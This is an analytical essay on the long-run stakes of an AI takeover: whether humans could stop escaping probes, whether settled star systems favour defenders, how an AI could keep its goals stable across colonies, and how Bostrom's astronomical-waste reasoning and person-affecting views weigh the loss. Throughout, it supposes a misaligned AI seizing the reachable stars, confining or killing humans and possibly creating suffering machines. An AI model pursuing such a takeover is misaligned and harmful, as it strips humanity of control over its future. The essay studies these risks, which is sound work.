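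A laser beam travels as fast as a recall signal and would work even on a probe that wasn't built to respond to one. Fired one year after launch, it would catch a probe moving at half the speed of light one light year from home. At that distance, infrared light from a mirror 10 kilometres wide would have spread into a spot about 2,300 kilometres across. Delivering 800 kilojoules to one square centimetre inside that spot would take more than fifty years of the world's present energy supply. A full Dyson swarm could provide the energy in under a millisecond, and would have enough power to sweep the area if the probe's exact position were unknown. Humans who controlled such a swarm soon after the launch might therefore shoot down a few escaping probes, although this would get harder as the probes got farther away.

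The same physics applies to humans fleeing an AI. *Outrunning the law* (Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2015) suggests that a weaker group's best option may be to leave at a significant fraction of the speed of light, before the stronger side can claim the possible refuges. Humans who left before a takeover at the practical speed limit would reach every destination ahead of an AI that launched later, as long as the AI gained nothing by stopping on the way. If they left at half the speed of light and the AI followed ten years later at 80 per cent, the AI would arrive first at any star more than about 13 light years away.

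## Whether settled star systems could be held or retaken

Anyone who reaches a star system after it has been settled can take it only by driving out the occupants. MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, thinks this would probably fail because star systems are defence-dominant, meaning that holding them requires far fewer resources than capturing them. This can be true even when destroying things is easier than protecting them. MacAskill counts nuclear weapons as defence-dominant, for example, because even a much stronger aggressor does not want to suffer a nuclear attack in return.

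### Why distance helps the defender

An attacker has to carry everything it needs across light years of space, probably in full view, while the defender already has a star, its planets and whatever it has built there. An invasion fleet must also be able to stop when it arrives, which would make it much heavier at launch. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probe, for example, weighs about a million times as much as the replicator it delivers. In a 2026 talk for 80,000 Hours about war between galaxies, which draws on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, Rob Wiblin calls invasion the least promising form of attack early in a war. The fleet's exhaust would point at the defender and reveal its approach for thousands of years.

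Lasers and fast projectiles don't need to slow down when they reach their target. A laser gives no warning, because the first light to arrive is the beam itself. But if the target is D light years away, the attacker has to aim using information that will be 2D years old when the beam arrives. A projectile can correct its aim as it gets closer, but a defender who sees the launch has up to D × (1/v − 1) years to prepare, where v is the projectile's speed as a fraction of the speed of light.

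| Distance | Age of targeting data when a beam arrives | Longest warning at 90% of light speed | Longest warning at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 20 years | 13 months | 5 weeks |
| 1,000 light years | 2,000 years | 110 years | 10 years |
| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda) | 5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

MacAskill suggests that the defender could move its resources at random. If a habitat orbiting a star changed its speed by one metre per second, 20 years later it would be nearly 2 million kilometres from its predicted position. Projectiles could follow it, but Wiblin points out that a defender only has to push them slightly off course. Sending light a short distance to do this takes much less energy than launching the projectile.

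The defender could also surround its system with dust. A spacecraft travelling at 90 per cent of light speed would hit a one-milligram grain with the energy of about 28 tonnes of TNT. Putting one such grain on every square metre of a sphere the size of Saturn's orbit would take about 3 per cent of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid, and would block less than a millionth of the star's light. An attacker could slow down to get through safely, but that would give the defender more time.

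A defender that expected to lose could still threaten to destroy the resources the attacker wanted. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Phil Torres's prediction of perpetual war in space, makes the same argument but limits it to resources other than the star. That is a large exception, since the sun contains over 99 per cent of the solar system's mass. A patient attacker might accept the destruction of everything else if it could keep the star.

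The same paper argues that plunderers would have no reason to attack anyone while billions of stars remained undefended. That argument wouldn't apply if an AI had settled every star within reach, because its rivals would have nowhere else to go. The paper also argues that defenders would have an "overwhelming advantage" unless the attacker had far better technology. MacAskill is less sure, noting that past periods of defence-dominance, such as those created by castles and trench warfare, ended when new weapons appeared. New inventions could make weapons more destructive when they arrive, though none will shorten the distance between stars.

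### A Dyson swarm is a large target

Random movement would protect a habitat much better than it would protect a Dyson swarm. A full swarm surrounds its star, whose position is easy to predict, so a beam aimed almost anywhere near the star would hit some collectors. If the collectors weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre, like those in the Mercury plan, and vaporising a kilogram takes about 10 megajoules, destroying the whole swarm would take about 1.6 × 10³⁰ joules. A second full swarm, turning a third of its own star's output into laser light, would produce that in less than four hours. This rough calculation ignores losses and assumes that the collectors absorb the beam instead of reflecting it, but it suggests that full swarms around neighbouring stars could severely damage each other.

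Habitats scattered around the same star would be much safer. If the attacker didn't know where they were, it would have to spread its beam over the whole region. Each habitat would then receive only about a third more light from the beam than it already got from its own star.

Wiblin reaches a similar conclusion for galaxies. Lasers would devastate Dyson spheres and planets, so a cautious civilisation would extract the hydrogen from its stars and distribute it among billions of habitats on irregular orbits, each with enough fuel for billions of years. He says this would be somewhat less energy-efficient than an orderly set of Dyson spheres. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible would therefore have to give some up for safety.

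After a surprise attack, survivors with hidden weapons could fire at the attacker's swarm, which would be just as easy to hit. An attacker 10 light years away would have to wait 10 years to see what its strike had done, and any ships it then sent would take at least another 10 to arrive. By the approximation for Mercury, survivors left with one square kilometre of collectors and the factories to go with it could have about 350 million square kilometres by then. The attacker could send its ships before firing the laser, but it would have to do so without knowing whether the strike would succeed.

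The defender's advantage grows with distance, so it is strongest between galaxies and weakest between neighbouring stars. This would make an AI's first colonies the hardest to defend, but that would help humans only if they had a large industry of their own and could survive a counterattack. Wiblin points out that Earth is an extremely vulnerable target because its orbit is predictable for billions of years. If humans recaptured the solar system while the AI held nearby stars, they would have to move much of their population and industry off Earth before they could safely attack.

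### First ownership could last

If defenders have the advantage, whoever settles a star system first can keep it. MacAskill allows that owners might later trade star systems or give some away, but he thinks the final distribution would depend heavily on the initial one. People who started with no stars would have little to trade, especially with an AI that could already do any work they offered. Wiblin expects that a settlement phase of a few million years, brief by cosmic standards, will almost entirely determine who owns the universe's resources in the long run.

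A colony would not need strong defences on the day it landed. MacAskill describes how rulers who can hold power for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a colony has a 10 per cent chance of losing its system in the first 10 years, 5 per cent in the next 20, 2.5 per cent in the next 40, and so on. Its chance of never losing the system is about 81 per cent, and most of the risk falls in the first 30 years. A rival's best opportunity would be soon after the probe arrived, before the colony had built much.

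Defence-dominance would also protect humans in any place they settled first. Wiblin says that even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would end up with fewer of them if it invaded a neighbouring galaxy than if it used its own. A human colony in another galaxy might therefore be safe even if an AI had taken everything around the colony.

As MacAskill cautions, ideas could still cross fixed borders, and sending a message takes far fewer resources than sending a fleet. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* expects anyone trying to spread a doctrine between stars to use signals and self-copying software instead of armies, although it also expects defences against these to improve greatly. If humans had lost the stars to an AI, their least resource-intensive option would be to persuade or hack its colonies by radio, but the colonies could refuse to listen.

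### The case for offence

*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, a 2025 forum post by Jordan Stone, predicts that attackers will eventually have the advantage. Stone argues that destructive power has always exceeded the power to defend or build, citing nuclear weapons, which could destroy in an hour a country that took thousands of years to create. MacAskill uses the same weapons as an example of defence-dominance. They disagree partly because Stone is asking whether a civilisation can be destroyed, while MacAskill is asking whether its territory can be taken.

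Stone cannot think of any defence against a self-replicating probe that studies its opponents' defences and redesigns itself to defeat them. The post quotes a scenario by the science fiction writer Charlie Stross, in which a malicious civilisation releases a single probe that copies itself, builds lasers and attacks every planet that shows signs of technology. Stone puts the chance that such machines could end a galactic civilisation at 75 per cent. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-In*, replies in the comments that Stross's probes kill civilisations that have not yet developed advanced technology. He thinks an advanced civilisation could probably find and destroy the machines before they became too dangerous.

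Stone's main example of a weapon that no defence could stop is vacuum decay. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its most stable state. If it isn't, a disturbance could start a change to a more stable state. The change would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming, and it would destroy all matter in its path. Stone puts the chance that this is possible at 50 per cent, based on a survey of physicists. Finnveden points out that the same physicists gave a much lower chance that anyone could cause it deliberately.

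The post also argues that if every settled system has even a tiny chance of starting such a disaster, a civilisation with enough systems will eventually suffer one. Ord illustrates this in a comment with a simple model. Each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying its own civilisation and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone's. Survivors can resettle planets that fail, so adding planets at first makes the whole civilisation safer, and the risk is lowest with about six. With a million planets, the chance that everyone dies in a given century is 63 per cent. To keep the risk for 100 billion settled systems at 1 per cent per century, each system's chance of destroying everyone could be no more than about one in 10 trillion.

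Ord's numbers are arbitrary, but an AI that settled the galaxy would face the same problem. It could reduce the risk, as Ord also suggests, by filling most systems with machines that only collect energy and could not start a disaster.

Stone admits to being very uncertain and to holding a minority view among people who have discussed the question. Finnveden puts the chance of offence-dominance at under 50 per cent, mainly because a defender can keep moving. Stone suspects that defence may have the advantage until civilisations can use the full output of a star. The swarm calculation somewhat supports this, at least between neighbouring stars.

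*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* casts doubt on whether anyone could build a weapon that destroys galaxies. Scattering the Milky Way's stars would take tens of millions of years or more and at least 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy in the mass of more than 3,000 suns. This is a good argument against a single enormous bomb, but it doesn't rule out either of Stone's weapons, because replicators would gather energy as they spread and vacuum decay would supply its own.

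### Destroying a system is not retaking it

Even if Stone is right about offence, humans might not get anything back. Vacuum decay would destroy the stars along with the AI that held them. A laser attack would leave the star and a great deal of debris, but humans would have to reach them before the AI's survivors rebuilt or its other colonies moved in. Replicators could remove the AI's machines and take over their material, but the makers of the replicators would have to keep control of them. Stone assumes that whoever released a galaxy-killing probe would die as well.

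Powerful weapons would also help the side with more stars. If an AI held a thousand nearby systems and humans held one, the AI could aim a thousand swarms at the humans. Even spread over the whole system, the beams would no longer be harmless, because habitats would receive more than a thousand times their normal light. Offence-dominance would therefore help the AI wipe out the humans far more than it would help the humans hurt the AI.

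Humans might gain more from a threat than from an attack. If they could trigger vacuum decay, they could demand a few galaxies in return for not doing so. An AI that valued its resources would have some reason to agree, but a stronger reason to prevent humans from ever gaining that ability. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that an institution with uncontested military and economic power could, using few of its resources, watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or settling empty parts of space. After a takeover, the AI would have that power on Earth.

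### Keeping the same goals

The AI might still lose control of its colonies through value drift, a gradual change in the goals of a civilisation or of machines that copy themselves over generations. Finnveden and colleagues think that digital minds could largely prevent it. An AI can store complete copies of itself in many places and correct errors in them, much as Ellery proposes for a probe's program.

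Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year, and an AI compares 11 copies annually and keeps the majority value. An error becomes permanent only if at least 6 copies of the same bit flip in the same year. There are 462 ways to choose 6 copies from 11, so the probability is about 462 × 10⁻³⁶ for each bit each year. For 10¹⁵ bits stored for 10 billion years, the chance of any permanent error is about 1 in 200 million. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently and machines keep replacing worn-out hardware.

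Storage is harder on a long flight because comparing copies takes power. A probe travelling to Andromeda at half the speed of light would take 5 million years. With the same error rate, its data would be practically random on arrival if it never powered up to correct errors. If it did so once a century, the chance of a permanent error would be about 2 per cent, and a few more copies would make that negligible.

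The AI could stop acting on its original goals even if they were stored perfectly, because it would have to keep learning. If its goals were mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, new experience could change them. For important or unfamiliar decisions, Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original AI from storage and telling it only what it needs to know. The AI could guard against a misleading briefing by restarting several copies, briefing each differently and having them discuss the answer. AIs doing routine work could return to a tested state at regular intervals. MacAskill compares consulting the restarted original to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

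Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution could more likely than not eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, provided that an AI with the intended goals can be built. They think people could probably learn to build one with enough time and effort, and a misaligned AI would have to learn this too.

In a comment on the report, Wei Dai raises a problem that stored copies don't solve. He imagines a civilisation whose fixed goal is to produce as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds a convincing argument for a design that seems to produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources, but the argument exploits a flaw in the AI's reasoning, and the design produces something else. If every AI in the civilisation has the same flaw, a vote won't catch the mistake, and neither will the stored original if it shares the flaw.

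Finnveden and colleagues mention the extreme precaution of forbidding all reasoning that might change the AI's values. Dai doubts that anyone could design a filter to reliably recognise such reasoning. In reply, Finnveden broadly agrees that a civilisation that keeps thinking about its values cannot be sure its conclusions are right, although it could repeat the reasoning under many conditions and have many different AIs review it. An AI with a simple goal might avoid some of these questions by thinking less about philosophy, but it would still have to think about strategy.

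### Drift between distant colonies

The speed of light would prevent distant colonies from making decisions together, so each would have to settle most new questions alone. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* compares communication delays of years or decades between nearby stars to those in ancient empires. Delays would last millennia across the galaxy and millions of years between galaxies. A colony could still check itself against the original by carrying a copy on board.

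Identical colonies could diverge even without copying errors. MacAskill points out that when a mind's preferences conflict, how it resolves them may depend on its circumstances at the time. An imperfectly trained AI might well have such conflicts. If it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, one colony might drop the first preference and another the third, and each could consistently defend its choice afterwards.

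Digital minds could also change their goals on purpose. MacAskill worries mainly that they would use this ability to make their beliefs unshakeable. For instance, a mind might choose to obey a certain teacher and to keep wanting to obey. An AI could protect its goals this way before launch, but it would also protect any mistakes in them. If it left its colonies free to revise their goals, some might adopt goals it would strongly oppose.

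A direct launch, with only two or three generations of copying, would give copying far fewer chances to go wrong. If each generation had an independent 1 per cent chance of producing a colony with different goals, about 97 per cent of colonies would still have the original goals after three generations and 79 per cent after 24. But colonies would then have to keep those goals for billions of years. With a one-in-a-billion chance of change each year, only 37 per cent would still have them after a billion years, and fewer than 1 in 20,000 after 10 billion. For 99 per cent to keep them for 10 billion years, the yearly risk would have to average about one in a trillion.

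Competition could make early drift worse. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* argues that an AI devoted to building spaceships would leave more descendants than one devoted to paperclips. This extends Hanson's point about fast-moving colonies to the colonies' goals. If defence was dominant, a colony that had come to value expansion for its own sake would have nowhere to grow once other colonies held every star within reach.

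Defence-dominance would also protect colonies that had turned against the AI. Aviel Parrack, in another comment on Stone's post, worries that humans in a defence-dominant universe would be unable to stop a splinter civilisation that did terrible things. An AI would be equally unable to subdue a disloyal colony in Andromeda. If attackers had the advantage, the AI might be able to crush the colony, but the colony might also be able to destroy its neighbours. So an AI could not rely on the same conditions both to keep rivals out and to keep its own colonies obedient.

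Suppose that after a billion years, half of the AI's colonies no longer share its goals. Those colonies still own their stars and can defend them against humans as well as against the AI. Humans would gain stars only if the colonies gave some away or left some empty within reach. Some colonies might become generous. Finnveden and colleagues think it possible that all civilisations that reflect deeply enough will end up behaving in similar ways, and if that behaviour happened to be kind, humans might receive a share. The machines might also break down and leave some systems empty, but humans would have to be alive, free to travel and able to get there before the neighbouring machines did.

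## How much value would be lost

If an AI permanently took the reachable stars, the size of the loss would depend on what humans would have done with them and on what the AI did instead. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the best-known estimate of what humans could do. The paper is about the cost of settling space late, not of losing it to someone else, so its argument needs some changes before it applies to an AI.

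### Bostrom's estimate

Stars are already burning their fuel with nobody there to use the energy. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people with good lives, so each century that expansion is delayed reduces the number of good lives that are ever lived.

To count those lives, Bostrom takes the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and gives it roughly 10¹³ stars. He assumes that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer, and he thinks that simulating a person's surroundings would add little. The supercluster could then run

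10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

human minds at once. If each of them lives for about a century, a century's delay costs 10³⁸ lives, which Bostrom converts to about 10²⁹ per second.

These people would be software. For a lower estimate that doesn't depend on digital minds, he supposes that an average star could support 10 billion biological humans. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and more than 10¹³ lives would be lost with each second of delay. He also mentions the astronomer Milan Ćirković's much higher estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives lost per century, but sets it aside because it assumes a civilisation could make good use of all the energy now going to waste.

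Both of Bostrom's estimates assume the lives would be worth living. He considers this a modest assumption, because most people think present lives are usually worthwhile, and a civilisation that could settle a supercluster could probably provide decent conditions. The supercluster is a tiny part of what anyone from Earth could reach. Applying the same reasoning to Ord's count of 10²¹ to 10²³ stars gives 10³¹ to 10³³ biological people alive at any one time.

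### Trading delay against risk

Bostrom argues that total utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed, even though these numbers seem to favor settling space as soon as possible. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, including that of people who don't exist yet. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades would lose only a minute fraction of that sum, while a disaster that prevents settlement would lose all of it. Bostrom estimates that lowering the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

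Bostrom's figure follows if the stars stay useful for at least a billion years, since 1 per cent of a billion is 10 million. Ord's rate of shrinkage, one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe per year, gives about 50 million years instead. The figures differ because Bostrom is thinking of stars that burn unused, while Ord counts galaxies that drift out of reach. Both losses can go into one formula. If a civilisation could use the stars for L years, a year's delay costs it roughly

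1/L + 1/(5 billion)

of the total. For L = 1 billion, it takes about 8 million years to lose 1 per cent, and for L = 100 billion it takes 48 million. The longer time is probably nearer the truth, because a civilisation that could feed stars to black holes would lose very little by letting them shine for a while first.

The choice between these figures hardly matters for decisions about AI. At Ord's rate, a ten-year pause in AI development would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a takeover by a five-millionth of a percentage point. The figures also assume that humans are otherwise nearly certain to keep control of the future. If they had only a 50 per cent chance, raising it by one percentage point would increase the expected total value by 2 per cent, enough to offset about 100 million years of delay.

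Permanent capture by an AI would prevent humans from ever settling space, rather than delay them. *Astronomical waste*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia, notes that people often use Bostrom's phrase for this larger loss too, although some writers call it "astronomical stakes" to avoid confusion. But Bostrom's argument doesn't quite show that an AI takeover would cause this loss. He describes safety as the probability that colonisation eventually happens, and the disasters he fears are those that destroy intelligent life from Earth or drastically limit its potential. If all that mattered was whether someone or something from Earth settled the stars, an AI could take over and settle them all without any loss of value.

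### What the AI's civilisation would be worth

The loss is therefore a difference:

loss = V_human − V_AI.

V_human is the expected value of the future if humans direct it, allowing for the chance that they waste or ruin it, and V_AI is the expected value if the AI directs it. As MacAskill points out, calling a takeover a disaster means comparing two civilisations. The table shows how the result depends on V_AI, using Ord's rate and assuming that a takeover is otherwise unlikely.

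| V_AI as a share of V_human | Loss from a takeover | Delay worth accepting to cut takeover risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | none |
| 90% | 10% | 5 million years |
| 25% | 75% | 38 million years |
| 0% | 100% | 50 million years |
| −100% | 200% | 100 million years |

Even if the AI's civilisation were 90 per cent as good as ours, it would be worth waiting millions of years to make a takeover slightly less likely. A ten-year pause that cut the risk by one percentage point would be a mistake only if the AI's civilisation were at least 99.99998 per cent as good as ours. So someone choosing between speed and safety only needs to know whether V_AI is lower than V_human. The exact size of V_AI matters more for comparing takeover with other disasters, such as a nuclear war that killed everyone and left the galaxies empty.

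Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has made a rough estimate of V_AI. In a post that *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes, he guesses that an unaligned AI's own flourishing might make up for about 25 per cent of the value lost by building it. He is very unsure of this figure and says that more thought could move it to zero or above 90 per cent.

Christiano warns against confusing an AI that deserves moral concern with an AI that wants good things. An AI might be able to suffer, and so deserve decent treatment, without being fit to decide what happens to billions of galaxies. In the long run, its preferences matter far more than its experiences, because they determine what it builds everywhere else. He thinks many people expect to be happy for our AI descendants because they picture AIs as our children. He considers it just as accurate to picture a corporation, such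 as an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe maximising profit.

He calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction counts as zero, an AI passes this test when V_AI is more than 90 per cent of V_human. He thinks some unaligned AIs might pass. His example is a civilisation that evolved inside a simulation of a planet like ours, since its members would have come about much as we did. But he calls this a hopelessly impractical way to make an AI, and there is no reason to expect a system built for commercial or military work to resemble it. He would still prefer an aligned AI to one that would probably be a good successor, because people who keep control can think longer before making an irreversible choice.

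*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that low estimates of V_AI often come from a stereotype of an AI that wants only paperclips or has more or less random preferences. An AI that learned most of what it knows from human writing might be less alien than that. However, a critic in the paper's comments does not expect most future minds to exist for the sake of economic production. If the critic is right, the number of happy minds would depend mainly on whether whoever was in charge wanted them to exist. An AI that only needed workers would make no more than the work required, and would make them happy only if that helped.

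An AI might also make its worker machines suffer. Pain seems to have evolved because it is good at guiding behaviour, and an AI might give its machines something similar if this was the most efficient way to get work out of them. It would not need to feel the sympathy that humans sometimes feel for those they use. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2015) argues more broadly that settling space would probably increase total suffering. Tomasik adds that intelligence would not prevent this, since plenty of brilliant people eat meat while knowing what the animals go through. If most of the AI's machines suffered, V_AI would be negative, and the takeover would be worse than an empty universe.

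Nobody knows how likely this is. It depends partly on what it takes for a machine to suffer. If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI could produce enormous numbers of victims by accident, whereas if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, the AI might produce almost none.

A human future could contain vast suffering too. Tomasik lists several ways settlement could multiply it even if humans stayed in control, beginning with the spread of wild animals to new worlds. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* points out that preventing extinction makes a future more likely but often doesn't reliably make it better. For someone who cares most about preventing suffering, V_human might be negative as well. An AI that filled the galaxies with unconscious machinery would then produce a gain in the formula instead of a loss. Ćirković complains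 in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that warnings about simulated agony leave out the happy simulations that might outweigh it. His objection is fair if happiness can outweigh agony, which some people deny.

Tomasik doesn't advise anyone to oppose settlement. Since many people care about it, he recommends working to make an intergalactic future good if it happens. People could no longer do that work if a misaligned AI controlled the expansion.

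### If the AI left humans the Earth

An AI could capture the resources of space without killing anyone. Bostrom (2026) says in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill all humans. According to the forum post *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, Christiano finds it plausible that AI would be at least somewhat kind to us, as we are somewhat kind to animals. Yudkowsky disagreed in the title of a later post, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (ASI means artificial superintelligence).

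If the AI left humans the whole solar system, they would have one of at least 10²¹ reachable stars. If it left them only the sunlight that falls on Earth, they would have about a billionth of the sun's output. Whether this is a terrible loss depends on how value grows with resources. The table compares four possibilities, treating every star as equal to the sun and using the lower count of 10²¹ stars. Each entry is the share of the reachable universe's value that humans would keep.

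| How value grows with energy | Humans keep Earth's sunlight | Humans keep the whole sun |
|---|---|---|
| In direct proportion | 1 part in 10³⁰ | 1 part in 10²¹ |
| With the square root | 1 part in 10¹⁵ | 1 part in 30 billion |
| By the same amount for every tenfold rise above the world's present energy supply | 12% | 39% |
| Towards a ceiling, reaching half of it at 100 times the present supply | 99% | practically 100% |

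If value grows in proportion to energy, being confined to the solar system is practically as bad as extinction. At Ord's rate, humanity's survival there would make up for less than a fifth of a millisecond's delay in settling the universe. Few people would accept that trade, because extinction would involve the deaths of billions. The linear view counts those deaths, but gives them no more weight than the same number of good lives that never begin.

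If value levels off as resources grow, the same takeover would lose very little. Under Bostrom's assumptions, one star could support 10 billion biological people or 10²⁵ digital ones, so humans with a whole sun could be far richer than they are now. They would still depend on the AI's goodwill, and that dependence could matter more than the loss of other galaxies.

Some kinds of value probably level off. Bostrom mentions diversity, which might grow more slowly as the population increases, but he thinks his conclusion holds as long as some significant part of what is good keeps accumulating. Suppose that 99 per cent of what a person cares about levels off early and 1 per cent grows with the number of stars. If the 1 per cent is a share of the value the person places on the best possible future, being confined to the solar system would lose 1 per cent of that value. If it means that each new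 star adds a hundredth as much value as the sun did, the value added by 10²¹ stars will far outweigh everything else. Bostrom's reply works only under the second interpretation, and there is no agreed way to decide which one is right.

Bostrom also says his conclusion could accommodate some discounting of the future, meaning that a benefit counts for less the later it comes. The discount would have to be very small. At a constant rate of a thousandth of a per cent per year, a benefit in Andromeda 2.5 million years from now would count for about one seventy-billionth as much as the same benefit today. At the 3 per cent that Bostrom uses as a medium rate in his 2026 paper, other galaxies would count for essentially nothing. Utilitarians commonly reject such discounting, since a person's suffering isn't less bad because it happens later.

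### Counting only people who already exist

Many people hold what philosophers call person-affecting views, which say that morality is about improving people's lives rather than creating more happy people. On the simplest version, nobody is wronged when 10³⁸ possible people never come into existence, so astronomical waste is no loss.

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if nobody now alive will live to use the stars, a person-affecting utilitarian should care about extinction mainly because it would cut an average of perhaps 40 years from each present life. That would be an enormous disaster, but one comparable to poverty or disease. He also argued that people shouldn't be so sure they will die before the stars become useful. If medicine could stop ageing, some people alive today might live for billions of subjective years, and he thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about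 1 per cent.

This restores some of the cosmic stakes, but possibly not much. If the sun's output alone were divided equally among 8 billion people, each person would have about 2,500 times as much energy as the whole world uses now. Each person's share of the reachable universe would add another 100 billion stars, and it is hard to see what anyone would do with them. Bostrom admits that money adds little to happiness beyond a certain point, but he thinks future technology might make it possible to keep turning resources into longer and richer lives.

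In his 2026 paper, Bostrom works out what a person-affecting view implies about when to build superintelligence. He supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average without it, and would have 1,400 years with it if it went well, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

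which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

Waiting can make superintelligence safer, but people die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. In Bostrom's basic model, people gain by waiting until the risk has fallen to

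(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so that r is about 0.105. Under the formula, the time to go ahead is when the risk has fallen to 19 per cent, after about nine years.

A total utilitarian who worried only about losing Ord's three galaxies a year would wait about 184 years under the same assumptions, until the risk was roughly 2 in a billion. This is unrealistic, because safety research would run into diminishing returns and other things could go wrong during the wait. If humanity also faced a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction each year from other causes, the total utilitarian would go ahead after about 60 years, at a risk of roughly 0.1 per cent. That is about 200 times lower than the risk at which someone following the person-affecting calculation would stop waiting.

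These calculations assume that failure means death. An AI that captured the stars but let people live would do much less harm by person-affecting standards. Bostrom says that, on his assumptions, the highest acceptable chance of creating a misaligned superintelligence might be close to 100 per cent if many people would survive it.

One problem with the 97 per cent figure is that it comes from an average. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. The calculation therefore treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to a certainty that 97 per cent of people die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Almost nobody would agree to the second outcome. In his more detailed models, which allow for people who value each additional year less than the one before, the recommended waits are somewhat longer. The mathematician Olle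 Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom hasn't abandoned his earlier view. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse the timing from an impersonal perspective too, but left it out for reasons of length. In a reply to a critic in the discussion of the paper, he says the person-affecting view might be one part of a more plausible ethics. People who give some weight to both views would care about the long-term value of settling space as well as the people dying now, and could support a pause of several years but perhaps not one of several generations.

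### Small chances of enormous stakes

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if our actions have even the slightest effect on the chance of eventual colonisation, this will outweigh their effect on its date. Many people distrust this reasoning when someone uses it to compare the distant future with present needs. By his digital estimate, a one-in-10²⁵ chance of securing the supercluster for one century is worth 10¹³ lives, more than a thousand times the number of people on Earth. Someone with a far-fetched plan could use such a calculation to argue that everyone should give them all their money.

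The estimates are also very uncertain. Bostrom's digital and biological estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵ because of a single assumption about what counts as a person. Multiplying a tiny probability by such an estimate can give almost any answer. Ćirković makes a related complaint about arguments against settling space. He says that people who take extremely improbable weapons seriously might as well take seriously a device that pacifies everyone within range.

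Whether to accept delay in order to reduce risk depends on the share of the total that each would lose, so the answer is the same whether the total is 10²³ lives or 10³⁸. The size of the total matters only when someone compares cosmic expansion with something else, such as curing malaria.

The probability of an AI takeover may not be tiny. Ćirković describes a rule called the asteroid test, under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest natural risk we can't avoid. Experts have traditionally put the chance that an asteroid causes human extinction at about one in 100 million per year. Even a 1 per cent chance of an AI takeover this century would be an annual risk about 10,000 times larger.

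The objection is stronger against claims about what one person can do. A treaty that cut the risk from 10 to 9 per cent would be worth having for the sake of people alive today alone. A donor whose gift might cut it by one part in a trillion can justify the gift only by multiplying a very small probability by a very large value. People who reject that reasoning can still think that a takeover would be a cosmic loss and that governments should try to prevent it.

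### Whether humans should expand at all

In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), Phil Torres argues that settling space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. Torres expects that people on different worlds would evolve, redesign themselves and develop their own cultures until they became separate species that could barely understand one another. Each would then have reason to fear its neighbours, and they would face what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. If one species built defences, it would look as though it was preparing to attack, and its neighbours would arm themselves in response, even if everybody wanted peace.

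On Earth, governments keep the peace by responding quickly to violence. Torres doubts that any government could do this between stars, because even a message takes years to arrive. Deterrence might fail too, because with billions of species nearby, the victim of an attack might not know whom to punish. Torres credits the political scientist Daniel Deudney's then forthcoming book *Dark Skies* with inspiring the argument. In an academic version quoted in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), Torres reverses Bostrom's starting point and says of colonisation, "the longer the delay, the better".

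Besides citing the advantages of defence, Ćirković replies that aggression and attachment to territory are products of natural selection, and that digital minds that no longer reproduce as animals do would probably lose these traits. This is not very convincing, partly because he also predicts that spaceship-building AIs would outcompete paperclip-makers. That would be natural selection among machines, and it could favour aggression too.

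Ćirković is more persuasive when he says that Torres's argument would also apply to people who stay on Earth. Technology will probably make them far more varied whether or not anyone leaves, and they will live much closer together than people around different stars. If variety inevitably leads to war, someone would have to suppress it on Earth too, which Ćirković finds repugnant. He also accuses Torres of treating a base on Mars, where messages take minutes to arrive, as if it raised the same problems as an empire of galaxies. He warns that if humans stay at home, others may take the resources they leave.

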